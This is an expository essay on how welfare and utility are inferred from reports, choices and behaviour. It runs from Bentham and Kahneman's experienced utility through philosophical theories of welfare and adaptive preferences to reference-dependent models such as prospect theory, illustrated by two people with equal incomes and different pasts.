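# Measuring Hidden Utility: How Welfare Is Inferred from Reports, Choices and Behaviour

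## Utility as a hidden quantity

Utility is a number that stands for how well off someone is, how they feel, or how strongly they want something. No instrument can measure it directly, so other people have to infer it from what they can observe, such as income, purchases, survey answers or facial expressions. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and, more recently, computer scientists have studied how to do this and how far to trust the results.

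Ana and Ben each earn 60,000 a year, but until recently Ana earned 30,000 and Ben earned 120,000. A helper, who might be a relative, a charity, a tax authority or a computer program, is trying to benefit them but can see only their current incomes, which are identical. Most people who hear about their past incomes will suspect that their cases differ, since Ana has twice the money she is used to and Ben has half. The baseline is the level of income a person is used to and judges the present by. Habituation is the movement of that baseline towards present circumstances. As it happens, the feeling that those circumstances cause grows weaker.

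The suspicion could be wrong. Ben may have taken the pay cut for a job he loves, and Ana may have debts. Even if it is right, the helper does not know how large the difference is or how long it will last.

### Welfare, experience and choice

The helper wants to know a person's welfare, which is how well that person's life goes for them. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in something else. Two narrower quantities often stand in for it. Experienced utility is how good or bad a person's experience feels, and decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Both terms come from *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997).

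A smoker who buys a packet every morning shows how decision utility, experience and welfare can differ. Her behaviour suggests that cigarettes have high decision utility for her, since she pays for them, goes out in the rain for them and gives up other things to have them. Her experience of smoking may be much poorer. Perhaps she enjoys the first cigarette of the day, while most of the others only relieve a craving that earlier cigarettes produced. Her lifetime welfare may be lower still, because the damage to her lungs appears decades later. Di Foggia, Arrigo and Beccarello (2025), in *Evolution and Theoretical Implications of the Utility Concept*, group smoking with reckless driving as something that brings pleasure and does objective harm. Some smokers say they regret nothing, and Kahneman and colleagues suspect that memory is part of the reason. People looking back give little weight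 to how long an experience lasted, so some intense pleasure can outweigh long stretches of mild discomfort.

A second smoker with identical receipts might enjoy all twenty cigarettes and knowingly accept the risk.

People's choices can also differ from what is best for them when they have made no mistake. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* define utility as the extent to which a person wants an outcome, whatever the motive. Their examples include a mother who knowingly takes on hardship for her children and a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. Although these choices are good evidence of what the two women care about, we can't reliably infer their welfare from them.

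Some economists now separate welfare from behaviour in their models. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) uses one function, U, for welfare and separate functions for a person's learned values and the rule by which the person acts. Following that rule can lower U. An analyst evaluates a policy by the U that people accumulate given how they actually behave under it. For the smoker, the analyst may take her long-run utility as the standard and count the times she acts on short-run utility instead as errors. But her receipts don't show which of the two is her welfare, so someone has to make that value judgement.

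### Thermometers without fixed points

A latent quantity is one that people infer rather than observe. Latent utility is the welfare, feeling or preference that a report, a bodily sign or a choice is supposed to indicate. The observable indicator is called a proxy. For example, the helper uses today's income as a proxy for how Ana and Ben are doing.

Temperature once posed a similar problem. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker marked off degrees by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another", according to *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of thermometry. Makers took their reference points from the melting point of butter, the cellar of the Paris observatory or the hottest day of the year in some city, as Time magazine recounts, and no two thermometers gave the same reading.

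Better workmanship alone would not have solved this problem, because testing whether mercury expands evenly as it warms requires already knowing the temperature, which the mercury was supposed to measure. The solution began with fixed points, which are phenomena that always occur at the same temperature, or close to it. Thermometer makers working independently can each mark the mercury's level in freezing and in boiling water and divide the space between the marks. Physicists could then compare mercury thermometers with alcohol and air thermometers, and compare all three with a theory of heat.

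Nobody has found a fixed point for welfare like the boiling point of water for temperature. It would have to be a circumstance that produces the same feeling in everyone. An income of 60,000 does not, and since people get used to their circumstances, it is hard to think of one that would. Two bodies' temperatures can also be ranked without a thermometer, by putting them in contact and seeing which way heat flows, but there is no such test for two minds. Jevons (1871), in *The Theory of Political Economy*, one of the founding works of mathematical economics, held that each person weighs motives only against other motives in the same mind, and that between the minds of A and B "there is a gulf".

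Utility is more like felt temperature than physical temperature, a comparison Kahneman and colleagues also make. Suppose a person puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a pail of warmer water. After a while, both hands feel neither hot nor cold. If both hands then move to a third pail, at a temperature midway between the two, the same water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. Ana and Ben are like those two hands, with income in place of water. Physicists built thermometers to measure temperature independently of how warm things feel. The helper has the opposite problem, because income can be measured to the last cent but the helper needs to know how it feels to each person.

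As with the pails, the stimulus that feels neutral varies with context, but Kahneman and colleagues argue that the neutral experience itself is constant. It could therefore serve as a natural zero for matching one person's feelings over time, and even for comparing people. That would be useful, but one fixed point is not enough to define a unit, and the Celsius scale needed two to define its degrees.

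### Rankings and amounts

Suppose Ana likes her present job better than her old one, and her old one better than having no job. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Ordinal utility only ranks outcomes, so any numbers in the same order would do as well. Cardinal utility also measures how much better one outcome is than another. The gaps between the numbers therefore matter, as they do in degrees Celsius, where the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30. The analyst can choose only the zero and the size of the unit.

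The helper needs more of this for some tasks than for others. Ana's own ranking is enough to pick the better of two jobs for her. To decide whether 1,000 would do more good for Ana or for Ben, the helper must compare a gain in one life with a gain in another, and a ranking within each life cannot support that. Claims about whole populations require even more. Knutsson (2016) considers what it would take to say that a group contains more happiness than suffering on balance. For a sum such as −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1 to mean something, one person's suffering would have to be exactly or roughly twice the happiness of each of three others. Length and weight have scales that allow such sums. Economists mostly deny that utility does, and Knutsson goes further, doubting that there are quantities of happiness and suffering with enough structure for them. If he is right, better instruments would not make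 the sums possible, because there would be no amount to measure. Someone could accept all of this and still believe that Ben feels worse than he did last year.

### From Bentham to Kahneman

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, called pain and pleasure the "sovereign masters" of mankind, which determine both what people do and what they ought to do. He held that the value of a pleasure to a single person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Jevons plotted intensity against time and took the area under the curve as the quantity of feeling, so that two days of a given happiness are worth twice as much as one. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would draw this curve by continuously registering a living person's pleasure. Colander (2007), in *Retrospectives*, recounts that Edgeworth believed advances in "physio-psychology"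 would make direct measurement possible.

The machine did not arrive, but economists found they could do a good deal without it. To predict what a consumer will buy at given prices, they need only the consumer's ranking of the options. Vilfredo Pareto therefore replaced the quantity of pleasure with an order of preferences, a step that Di Foggia and colleagues treat as a turning point. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins defined economics as a science of choice under scarcity, and denied that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's had a scientific basis. Paul Samuelson then proposed starting from purchases alone. If Ana buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, she has revealed a preference for tea, and the theory requires only that her purchases be consistent.

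Kahneman and colleagues identify two reasons that economists gave for dropping experience. These economists argued that nobody can observe or measure it, and that measuring it is unnecessary because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them, so their choices will contain all the information there is. The second reason is more important, because if it held, the failure to build Edgeworth's machine would hardly matter.

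Not everyone shared economists' loss of interest. *The Evolution of Eupathics*, a history of subjective measures of wellbeing, traces them to research on marital success, education and personality in the 1920s and 1930s, when economists were settling on rankings.

Cardinal utility returned to economics in the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive it from choices between lotteries. We can set Ana's utility at 0 for an income of 30,000 and 1 for an income of 120,000. We then offer her either 60,000 for certain or a lottery that pays 120,000 with probability p and 30,000 otherwise, and adjust p until she does not care which she gets. If that happens at p = 0.5, then 60,000 has utility 0.5 for her. The lottery pays 75,000 on average, so she would give up 15,000 of expected income to avoid the risk. The resulting utility numbers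 are cardinal if her choices among lotteries meet certain consistency conditions.

These numbers also represent decision utility. If Ben's tipping point is also 0.5, then 60,000 has utility 0.5 for both of them. This match is not evidence that they feel alike, because the analyst set the 0 and the 1 separately for each person.

Kahneman and colleagues (1997) reintroduced experience into the study of utility with the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The one on the left gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast, and he gasps and pulls his hand away. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is again indifferent between the toasters. His decision utilities for the two are therefore equal, even though his experienced utilities differ greatly. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people with normal memory make milder errors of the same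 kind, which makes "people maximise their utility" a claim that evidence can refute rather than an assumption.

The paper proposes recording feeling moment by moment and adding it up over time, instead of using choices, and proves that this is legitimate under three conditions. Adding a stretch of neutral feeling to an episode must leave its total value unchanged. Raising the feeling at any moment must never lower the total. Swapping one part of an episode for a better part must improve the whole, whatever comes before or after. Given some technical assumptions, there is then a function v, with v(0) = 0, such that the better of two episodes is always the one with the larger integral of v(feeling) over time. The moments need only a ranking and a neutral point, because comparisons between episodes of different lengths determine the relative value of each feeling per minute. If ten minutes of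 one pleasure are exactly as good as twenty minutes of another, the first has twice the value per minute. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, make the parallel with von Neumann and Morgenstern explicit, using time to measure pleasure where the earlier theory used chance to measure decision utility.

In "Back to Bentham?", Kahneman and colleagues return only partly to Bentham's view of utility, because their analysis applies only where a separate value judgement has already made experience the relevant standard.

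### The argument in six steps

In this section, an ethical agent is anyone or anything that acts for other people's good. The argument for treating such an agent's task as a problem of inference is as follows.

1. An ethical agent needs to know people's welfare.
2. Welfare depends at least partly on the person's own mind.
3. The same circumstances produce different states of mind in different people, partly through habituation.
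4. Others cannot observe those states directly.
5. So the agent must infer welfare from what it can observe.
6. Every such inference needs assumptions that the observations do not supply.

There is some merit in respecting people's choices and leaving their welfare to them. Kahneman and colleagues think that people often choose badly, but they still see a sound case against interference, because freedom is valuable and those with coercive power may abuse it. Respecting choices is little help, though, when the agent has one sum of money to give to Ana or Ben, since each of them would presumably choose to have it.

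Step 2 is a weak claim, since "at least partly" allows that health, friendship and other things might also matter in their own right. Step 3 is an empirical claim, and habituation is a matter of degree. Di Foggia and colleagues give the example of an air conditioner, whose material benefit lasts while the pleasure of having it fades with habit. Suppose Ana and Ben differ only in their pasts. They are equally well off today if neither gets used to income at all, or if both have already got used to 60,000 completely. Their welfare differs only between these extremes, so the helper has to know how strong habituation is and how fast it works, which payslips don't show.

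The word "directly" matters in step 4. Kahneman and colleagues argue that private events can be measured. They point out that loudness is private too, and that psychologists have found that reported loudness rises with a sound's physical intensity in an orderly way that is similar across people. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks measurement is hopeless, but it doesn't refute step 4, because the psychologists still infer the sensation from the report and take similar patterns of report as a sign of similar sensations.

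Step 6 is about this kind of assumption. Suppose the helper asks Ana and Ben how satisfied they are and both answer 7 out of 10. They may feel the same, or Ben may feel better than Ana, because someone used to 120,000 a year expects more of life before calling it a 7. Both explanations fit the answers. Economists call a quantity identified when the data, given stated assumptions, determine its value. If Ana and Ben use the scale in the same way, their answers identify the difference in how they feel as zero, but the answers are no evidence about how either of them uses the scale.

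The helper can know a good deal even if step 6 is true. Thermometry also rested on unproved assumptions, and physicists made progress by comparing instruments that were unlikely to go wrong in the same way. The helper can likewise compare what Ana and Ben say with what they choose and how they behave. Agreement among the three is stronger evidence if the assumptions behind each could fail separately. If a person's baseline shifts their answers, choices and behaviour together, all three can agree and still mislead.

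## Why welfare is held to be subjective

Step 2 of the argument is the claim that welfare depends at least partly on the person's own mind. If it were false, the helper could find out how Ana and Ben are doing in much the same way as finding out what they earn. People who accept it often call welfare "subjective", but that word can mean three different things:

- Welfare consists entirely of states of mind, such as pleasure and pain.
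- Something is good for a person only if it connects with what that person wants, likes or cares about.
- Only the person can know how well their life is going.

Someone can believe one of these without the others. Suppose Ben badly wants his daughter to be happy in the city she has just moved to. If it is good for him to get what he wants, his welfare depends on his attitudes. But it doesn't consist entirely of his states of mind, because it also depends on whether his daughter is happy, and her flatmate may know more about that than he does. Conversely, knowledge is at least partly a mental state, but a theory on which it benefits people whether or not they care about it is an objective theory of welfare, as Heathwood (2014) points out in *Subjective theories of well-being*.

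Heathwood calls a theory of welfare subjective if everything it counts as good in itself for a person either is the object of a favourable attitude of hers or includes such an attitude. The second option is needed to cover happiness. A woman who is happy about her job may have no attitude towards happiness, because she has never thought about it, but being happy about her job is already a favourable attitude. "Good in itself" excludes things like money, which benefit people only through what they lead to.

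### Pleasure, desire and lists

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* tests Bentham's version of this view. A soul waiting to be born may choose eighty years of a rich human life, or the life of an oyster that feels faint pleasure and lives as long as the soul likes. If only intensity and duration count, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice. Some people accept this conclusion, but John Stuart Mill avoided it by holding that pleasures also differ in quality, so that no amount of a lower pleasure is worth as much as a higher one.

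Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure and pain are. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, describes lobotomy patients who report that they still feel pain but no longer mind it. He himself would have felt cheated if his leg muscles had not hurt after his first marathon. A person can therefore feel pain without minding it, and Sumner concludes that minding it makes a life worse, not the sensation itself. He takes a distinction between pain and suffering from Eric Cassell, who writes on the goals of medicine. One of Cassell's cases was a 35-year-old sculptor with breast cancer. She was in severe pain, but she also suffered because the treatment had changed her face, taken most of her hair and confined her to bed. A device that measured the intensity of her pain from her nerves would have missed much of this suffering. If hedonists mean pleasure and suffering in this wider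 sense, the hidden part of welfare includes more than sensations.

Desire theorists hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, traces how economists came to this view. In 1920, Arthur Pigou still thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. He proposed to measure them in money, and recognised that money could do this only indirectly, through people's desires. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences, which had been a proxy for welfare, as welfare itself. This made welfare look easier to measure, but that is no reason to think the theory is true.

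Other people can often check whether a desire has been satisfied, for example whether Ana got the promotion she wanted. It is harder to establish what she desires, how strongly, and which of her desires matter for her welfare. A man may long for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become allergic to cherries. Many desire theorists therefore count only what people would want if they knew and vividly appreciated the facts. Nobody can observe those desires, since in many cases the person doesn't have them.

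Informed desires may also be the wrong ones to satisfy. The philosopher James Griffin remarked that he might love caviar if he were better educated, but that giving it to him now would not benefit him. One repair is to ask what his informed self would want for his actual self. But the informed self might despise the actual one, and if we stipulate that he wants what is good for him, the definition becomes circular. Heathwood thinks the simple theory can explain the pie example without such changes. Eating the pie satisfies one desire but frustrates many later ones, such as the desire not to be ill, so it is good in one respect and bad overall.

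Addiction is a harder case for theories that measure welfare by adding up satisfied desires. Derek Parfit imagined an injection that makes a person wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which is free, always available and gives no pleasure. On a simple count the addict gains every morning, but few people would accept the injection. Heathwood suggests counting only desires for things that truly appeal to the person, and leaving out mere dispositions to pursue something. Purchase records, such as the smoker's receipts, don't show which of these led to a purchase.

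Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge, health and freedom, benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Some say this is because these goods develop human nature. Much of such a list can be observed directly. A doctor can examine Ana, and a lawyer can say whether the law allows her to own property or leave the country, though it is harder to check whether she dares to use such freedoms. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, treats purchasing power, education and lifespan as easy to measure, but finds no obvious objective measure for autonomy, dignity, liberty or the quality of relationships. Even if every item were measured, someone would still have to combine them into one index, and Pivato asks what would justify using the same index for two people with very different goals.

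Most lists also include items that involve states of mind. Friendship without affection is hardly friendship, and someone in constant pain is not in good health. Step 2 therefore holds on any list with such an item, and would be false only if welfare consisted entirely of outward conditions.

### The argument that a good must appeal to its owner

Subjectivists claim more than that a few mental states belong on the list of things that are good for a person. Their main argument comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, who wrote in 1986 that what is good in itself for a person must have some connection with what that person would find compelling or attractive, at least if rational and aware. He thought that denying this would leave us with "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

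Heathwood admits that quoting this to an objectivist may seem to beg the question, and he also offers a case. Henry reads a philosophy book which convinces him that knowledge is one of the basic goods of life, so he studies an entomology textbook and learns a great deal about insects. He doesn't care about what he has learned, he never will, and it has no use in his life. If Henry is no better off, knowledge is not good for people independently of their attitudes. An objectivist could remove knowledge from the list of basic goods, but a similar case can be given for freedom, or for anything else that has no necessary connection with attitudes, because someone can always have it and remain indifferent to it.

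Sumner (1995), in *The Subjectivity of Welfare*, defines welfare as the value a life has *for* the person living it, as distinct from its moral or artistic value, and holds that a theory of welfare must explain this relation. He argues that subjective theories can explain it by pointing to the person's own concerns, but that objective theories cannot. He finds that the best objective attempts, by Aristotle and G. E. Moore, fail, and concludes that no objective theory can be correct. That is a strong conclusion to draw from failed attempts, since someone might still find a better explanation.

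Objectivists also use cases to support their view. John Rawls imagined a person whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks. Some subjectivists, including Rawls, accept that this could be a good life for that person, and they can add that a life may be good for someone without being admirable. In a case of Thomas Nagel's, a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult in the condition of a contented infant, with a custodian who satisfies his remaining desires. The same reply helps less here, because people pity the man for his own sake even though he doesn't mind his condition.

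A desire theorist might appeal to what the injured man wanted before the injury, but past desires don't usually settle what is good for someone now. If someone has wanted for years to go skydiving on their fortieth birthday and now dreads it, most people would say they are better off not going.

Another worry is that explaining welfare by desire gets the explanation backwards. People who want to write a great novel usually want to because they think it worth doing, so its worth, as they see it, doesn't come from satisfying the desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives this idea, which comes from Aristotle, as a reason to doubt that satisfying a desire is what makes anything good for us.

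On a common reading of Railton's remark, nothing is good for a person unless the person values that very thing. Fanciullo objects in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that infants, cats and dogs probably can't value anything in this sense, though health and happiness are surely good for them. He also imagines someone who spends a whole life enjoying food, dancing and books but never values enjoyment. It seems wrong to say that this life was no better than one spent staring at a wall without emotion.

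Fanciullo's alternative asks only for some positive feeling in connection with the good. It still implies that a woman's job, family and religion are not good for her in themselves if she finds the job tedious, the family manipulative and the religion demeaning, and nothing about any of them attracts her. No sensible person would insist otherwise. On this reading, Railton's remark is a condition that hedonists, desire theorists and objectivists can all accept. It is therefore a much weaker argument for full subjectivism, but it is enough for step 2. If nothing benefits people without engaging their feelings somehow, a helper who has found that Ana has health, friends and freedom still has to find out whether they mean anything to her.

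### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine, tests whether states of mind are all that matters. The machine never breaks down and gives you whatever experiences you most value, such as writing a great novel, bringing about world peace or attending an early Rolling Stones gig. Once connected, you would not know that none of it was real. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a big mistake, because we want to do certain things and be a certain way, and the machine supplies only the experience of doing so.

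If he is right, welfare doesn't consist entirely of states of mind, but it can still depend on attitudes. Someone who wants to write a novel does not want the illusion of having written one, so a desire theorist can explain why the machine is a poor choice. This is also compatible with Railton's condition, since the person on the machine lacks the thing that appealed to them.

Sumner warns against concluding too quickly from Nozick's experience machine that welfare depends on more than experience. People may refuse to plug in out of caution, because it is hard to imagine the choice without also imagining power failures or sadistic operators. Many of them happily choose illusion for an evening at the cinema. Or they may think a life of illusion unworthy of a human being, which is different from thinking it bad for the person who lives it. Sumner nevertheless agrees with Nozick. People are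 hurt and angry when they discover that their achievements, or the affection of their friends, were an elaborate deception, and he thinks this makes sense only if it mattered to them how things really were.

A hedonist can answer that the hurt begins with the discovery, and that a deception nobody uncovers does not harm its victim. Hedonists can also explain why the intuition against the machine is so strong. People who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, while those who believe in the value of real novels and real friends get absorbed in them and enjoy themselves more, so the belief would be useful even if it were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls this the hedonist's best reply and criticises philosophers who dismiss hedonism after only a brief discussion of the machine. The case is evidence against hedonism but does not refute it.

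Nozick's experience machine challenges the idea that only the person can know how well their life is going. If Nozick is right, two people can have identical experiences but differ in welfare, and the one on the machine doesn't know they are worse off. Heathwood mentions an affair that a person's spouse never discovers. Anyone who thinks the affair harms the spouse must accept that neighbours who know about it may know more about the spouse's welfare than the spouse does.

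Unlike many desire theorists, Sumner insists that nothing can make a life better or worse unless it affects the person's experience, directly or indirectly. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and years later the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowing. An unrestricted desire theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life better. Parfit found this implausible, and Sumner considers it a decisive objection to the theory. On Sumner's view, the undiscovered affair would be harmless to the partner unless it changed something the partner could feel, such as the warmth of the marriage.

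### Contentment under deprivation

Aesop's fox cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable to question whether social arrangements should be judged by how well they satisfy people's wants. If someone fences off the vineyard, the fox loses nothing by that test, because he no longer wants the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't reach them. Preferences shaped by what people can get are called adaptive preferences.

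In a passage reproduced in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the economist Amartya Sen wrote that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still rank high in happiness or desire-fulfilment after learning to have "realistic" desires and to "take pleasure in small mercies". People's sense of what is possible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that poverty and oppression deform preferences, and that satisfying those preferences does not make people better off. If it did, there would be less reason to improve the circumstances of people who had learned to want very little.

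Not all these cases work in the same way. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which draws on the choices of young people who had rejected higher education, contrasts Elster's sour grapes with the self-abnegation that concerns Sen and Nussbaum. A school-leaver with sour grapes may call university a waste of time, while a self-abnegating one may say it is not for people like her without disparaging university itself.

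The objection to subjectivism runs as follows.

1. People adapt to deprivation.
2. People who have adapted report contentment.
3. They are nevertheless badly off.
4. So contentment is not welfare.

How far people adapt is a factual question, but few would deny premise 1 altogether. However, the premise covers too much. There is nothing wrong with the adaptive preference of someone who loses a leg, gives up football and comes to love swimming. The Stoics recommended fitting one's desires to what is possible. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, observes that few commentators would dismiss such preferences entirely. The argument therefore needs a way to distinguish resignation from sensible adaptation.

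A hedonist can reply that the reports in Premise 2 are faulty evidence. A woman who eats once a day may tell an interviewer that she is content because she expects nothing more, or because her neighbours have less, but she still feels hungry at night. A desire theorist can similarly ask whether she would take a second meal if someone offered it. If she would, she wants it, and is content only in the sense that she is making the best of things. Both replies accept that her welfare depends on her own mind and question only whether the interviewer has learned what she feels or wants. They probably account for most real cases of hunger and illness, which hurt whatever people say about them, but not for someone who has adapted completely, like Nagel's patient, who feels fine and wants nothing else.

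A subjectivist can reject premise 3 for such people and accept that they are well off. This is less shocking than it sounds, because a contented slave has a claim to freedom however well the slave feels, so high welfare would not excuse the slaveholder. A person can also be well off and still have much to gain from a different life. But many people would pity the slave for the slave's own sake, and such a subjectivist has to regard that pity as a mistake.

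Other subjectivists accept all three premises but revise their theory to say that contentment amounts to welfare only when it is informed and autonomous, the view Sumner came to defend. The fox's contentment is not informed, because the grapes are in fact sweet. A young monk in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry also fails the information test. He has lived in a monastery since early childhood, and when offered work outside as a cook or a gardener, he stays because he has no conception of either life. But a woman who stopped wanting an education because she knew she would never get one may have no false beliefs. The theory then needs the autonomy test to rule out her contentment as welfare, and that test is hard to state because everyone's preferences come partly from circumstances they didn't choose.

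The revision is also in tension with the idea behind subjectivism, which Hawkins describes as the authority of the individual's own evaluative perspective. Hawkins adds that any plausible theory must still find fault with some of an individual's attitudes. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* argues that it is difficult to separate flawed attitudes from sound ones, especially while leaving the individual with the final say. Heathwood rules out avoiding this difficulty by defining the ideal chooser as someone who wants the right things, because that would be an objective list theory in disguise.

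Discounting adapted preferences can also be disrespectful, because it means telling a woman who says she is content that her contentment does not count, often on the word of someone much richer. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* adds the political worry that stricter tests on desires may encourage policies that override what people actually want. The usual answer is that a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications. A person can believe that the woman is badly off and also that nobody has the right to interfere with her choices.

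This answers the worry about policy better than the charge of disrespect, since the judgement itself may offend her. The judgement may also be wrong, because the people who make it have adapted to their own circumstances. Someone used to 120,000 a year may find a life on 60,000 pitiable. An observer who discounts the woman's contentment because she is used to little should, by the same reasoning, discount Ben's disappointment because he is used to a lot. The charge of disrespect is weakest against those who treat her contentment as faulty evidence, because they can ask her about the hunger and the second meal and take her answers seriously.

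### What a measurer would look for

A hedonist would tell the helper to find out how Ana's and Ben's days feel and how much they mind the unpleasant parts. Income matters only through its effect on those feelings. If Ben thinks about his old salary for ten minutes on payday and is cheerful for the rest of the month, the pay cut has done him little harm, at least directly.

On a desire theory, the helper must learn what Ana and Ben each want and how strongly, and then check whether they have it. Ben may care most about having time to visit his daughter, which his new job allows. Ana may have wanted to be free of debt but still owe money. If only informed desires count, the helper must also estimate what they would want if they knew more, including how they would feel about an outcome once they were used to it.

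An objectivist would tell the helper to look at medical records, friendships, legal rights and what 60,000 can buy, and to decide how much each item counts. Ana's and Ben's past incomes matter much less on this view, since the same sum pays the same rent whatever they earned before. On hybrid theories, a good such as friendship benefits people only if they want or enjoy it, so the helper would need to know whether Ana has friends and whether she likes their company.

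## Models of utility relative to a baseline

Most theories of welfare give some weight to feelings, so the helper wants a formula that predicts how 60,000 a year feels to Ana, who used to earn 30,000, and to Ben, who used to earn 120,000. Psychologists and economists have proposed several. In all of them, the same income can feel different to people with different baselines, but the formulas differ in what sets the baseline and how long its effects last.

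### What counts as habituation

Habituation is the movement of a person's baseline towards their present circumstances, whether those have improved or worsened. *Hedonic Capital*, a paper on why wellbeing tends to return to its usual level, describes people as recovering from bad events as well as getting used to good ones. Ana's pleasure in her raise and Ben's disappointment should therefore both fade.

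Behavioural psychologists define habituation by what an animal does. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* defines it as a decrease in the behavioural response to a stimulus when the stimulus is presented repeatedly. Behaviour is easier to observe than feeling, but a response can weaken for reasons unrelated to a moving baseline.

Diminishing marginal utility means that, for the same person at the same moment, each extra thousand adds less utility than the one before. Another 1,000 might pay for Ana's dentist if her income is 30,000 a year, but only a slightly better hotel room if it is 120,000. The effect doesn't depend on her past, so it cannot by itself make her utility differ from Ben's.

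Comparison with other people can quickly change how an income feels. If all Ben's neighbours get a large raise, his income of 60,000 may feel smaller the next morning, even though neither his income nor the income he is used to has changed.

The fourth slice of bread gives Ana less pleasure than the first because she is full, but the satiation wears off by breakfast, when the first slice is as good as ever. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats reward as movement of the body's state towards a set point. Eating moves Ana's state relative to a fixed set point, whereas getting used to a salary moves the standard she compares it with.

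When a person's tastes change, they come to want different things. Ben may lose interest in restaurants because he has discovered that he likes cooking, and he would now turn down a free restaurant dinner. If he had only got used to restaurants, he would still prefer them to eating at home and would miss them if he stopped going.

### From lifted weights to expected salaries

The American psychologist Harry Helson developed adaptation-level theory in the 1940s. In this theory, people judge a stimulus against a neutral level that shifts with experience. A parcel feels heavy after a morning of lifting letters and light after a morning of lifting crates. Helson calculated the neutral level as a weighted geometric mean of the stimuli being judged, the background and past stimuli. A geometric mean averages proportions, so the geometric mean of 30 and 120 is 60, which is twice 30 and half of 120.

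The economist Harry Markowitz introduced a baseline into economics in 1952. He started from an informal survey, which Scholten and Read describe in *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*. People preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1 to 10 cents for certain, but they preferred $1 million for certain to a one-in-ten chance of $10 million. With losses they did the reverse, accepting a certain loss of 10 cents but gambling to avoid a certain loss of $1 million. Markowitz explained these answers by making utility depend on gains and losses relative to "customary wealth", not on wealth itself. Customary wealth was a person's present wealth unless they had recently had a windfall gain or loss, which implies that a windfall becomes customary after a while.

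In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied Helson's theory to happiness. If the neutral level rises with whatever people get, a society can grow richer for a century without anyone feeling better. This idea became known as the hedonic treadmill. Its strict form is the conjecture that people adapt completely, which has to be tested against evidence.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, concerns choices under risk. Its value function v assigns a number to x, the gain or loss relative to a reference point. The curve flattens out as gains grow, so people tend to be cautious with gains. It also flattens out as losses grow, so they tend to gamble when every option is a loss. And it is steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman gave the function this form:

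v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −k(−x)^β for losses.

Tversky and Kahneman's typical estimates were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for k. Suppose Ana's reference point is 30 and Ben's is 120, in thousands. Ana's gain of 30 then has a value of about 20, and Ben's loss of 60 has a value of about −83. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve to choices between gambles, so these values represent decision utility and don't show that Ben feels four times as bad as Ana feels good.

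The *Prospect Theory* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example of Kahneman's that resembles the case of Ana and Ben. Anthony has $1 million and Betty has $4 million. Each can choose either to own $2 million for certain or to take a gamble with equal chances of ending up with $1 million or $4 million. If they have the same utility function for wealth, they should make the same choice, since the outcomes are identical. Prospect theory predicts that Betty, for whom $2 million is a loss, will gamble, and that Anthony will probably take the sure thing. The prediction for Anthony is less secure, because the gamble is worth $2.5 million on average and a value function with an exponent of 0.88 is not curved enough to make him prefer the sure thing.

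People also vary too much for a single curve to describe them all. When Scholten and Read tested Markowitz's questions systematically, most people followed his pattern for gains, but for losses people split into five groups, including some who always gambled, some who never did, and some with no definite pattern. Scholten and Read conclude that there is no typical decision maker, which is a problem for a helper who wants to use the same curve for Ana and Ben.

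Kahneman and Tversky did not specify how people form their reference points. Economists usually assumed that the reference point was the status quo. But once Ana and Ben have started their new jobs, the status quo is 60,000 for both, so neither has gained or lost anything relative to it.

In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) proposed that a person's reference point is what they recently expected. In their model, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if they earned less before. People who were unsure what would happen compare the outcome with each one they thought possible. Someone who might have got nothing or $100, and gets $50, is relieved not to get nothing and disappointed not to get $100.

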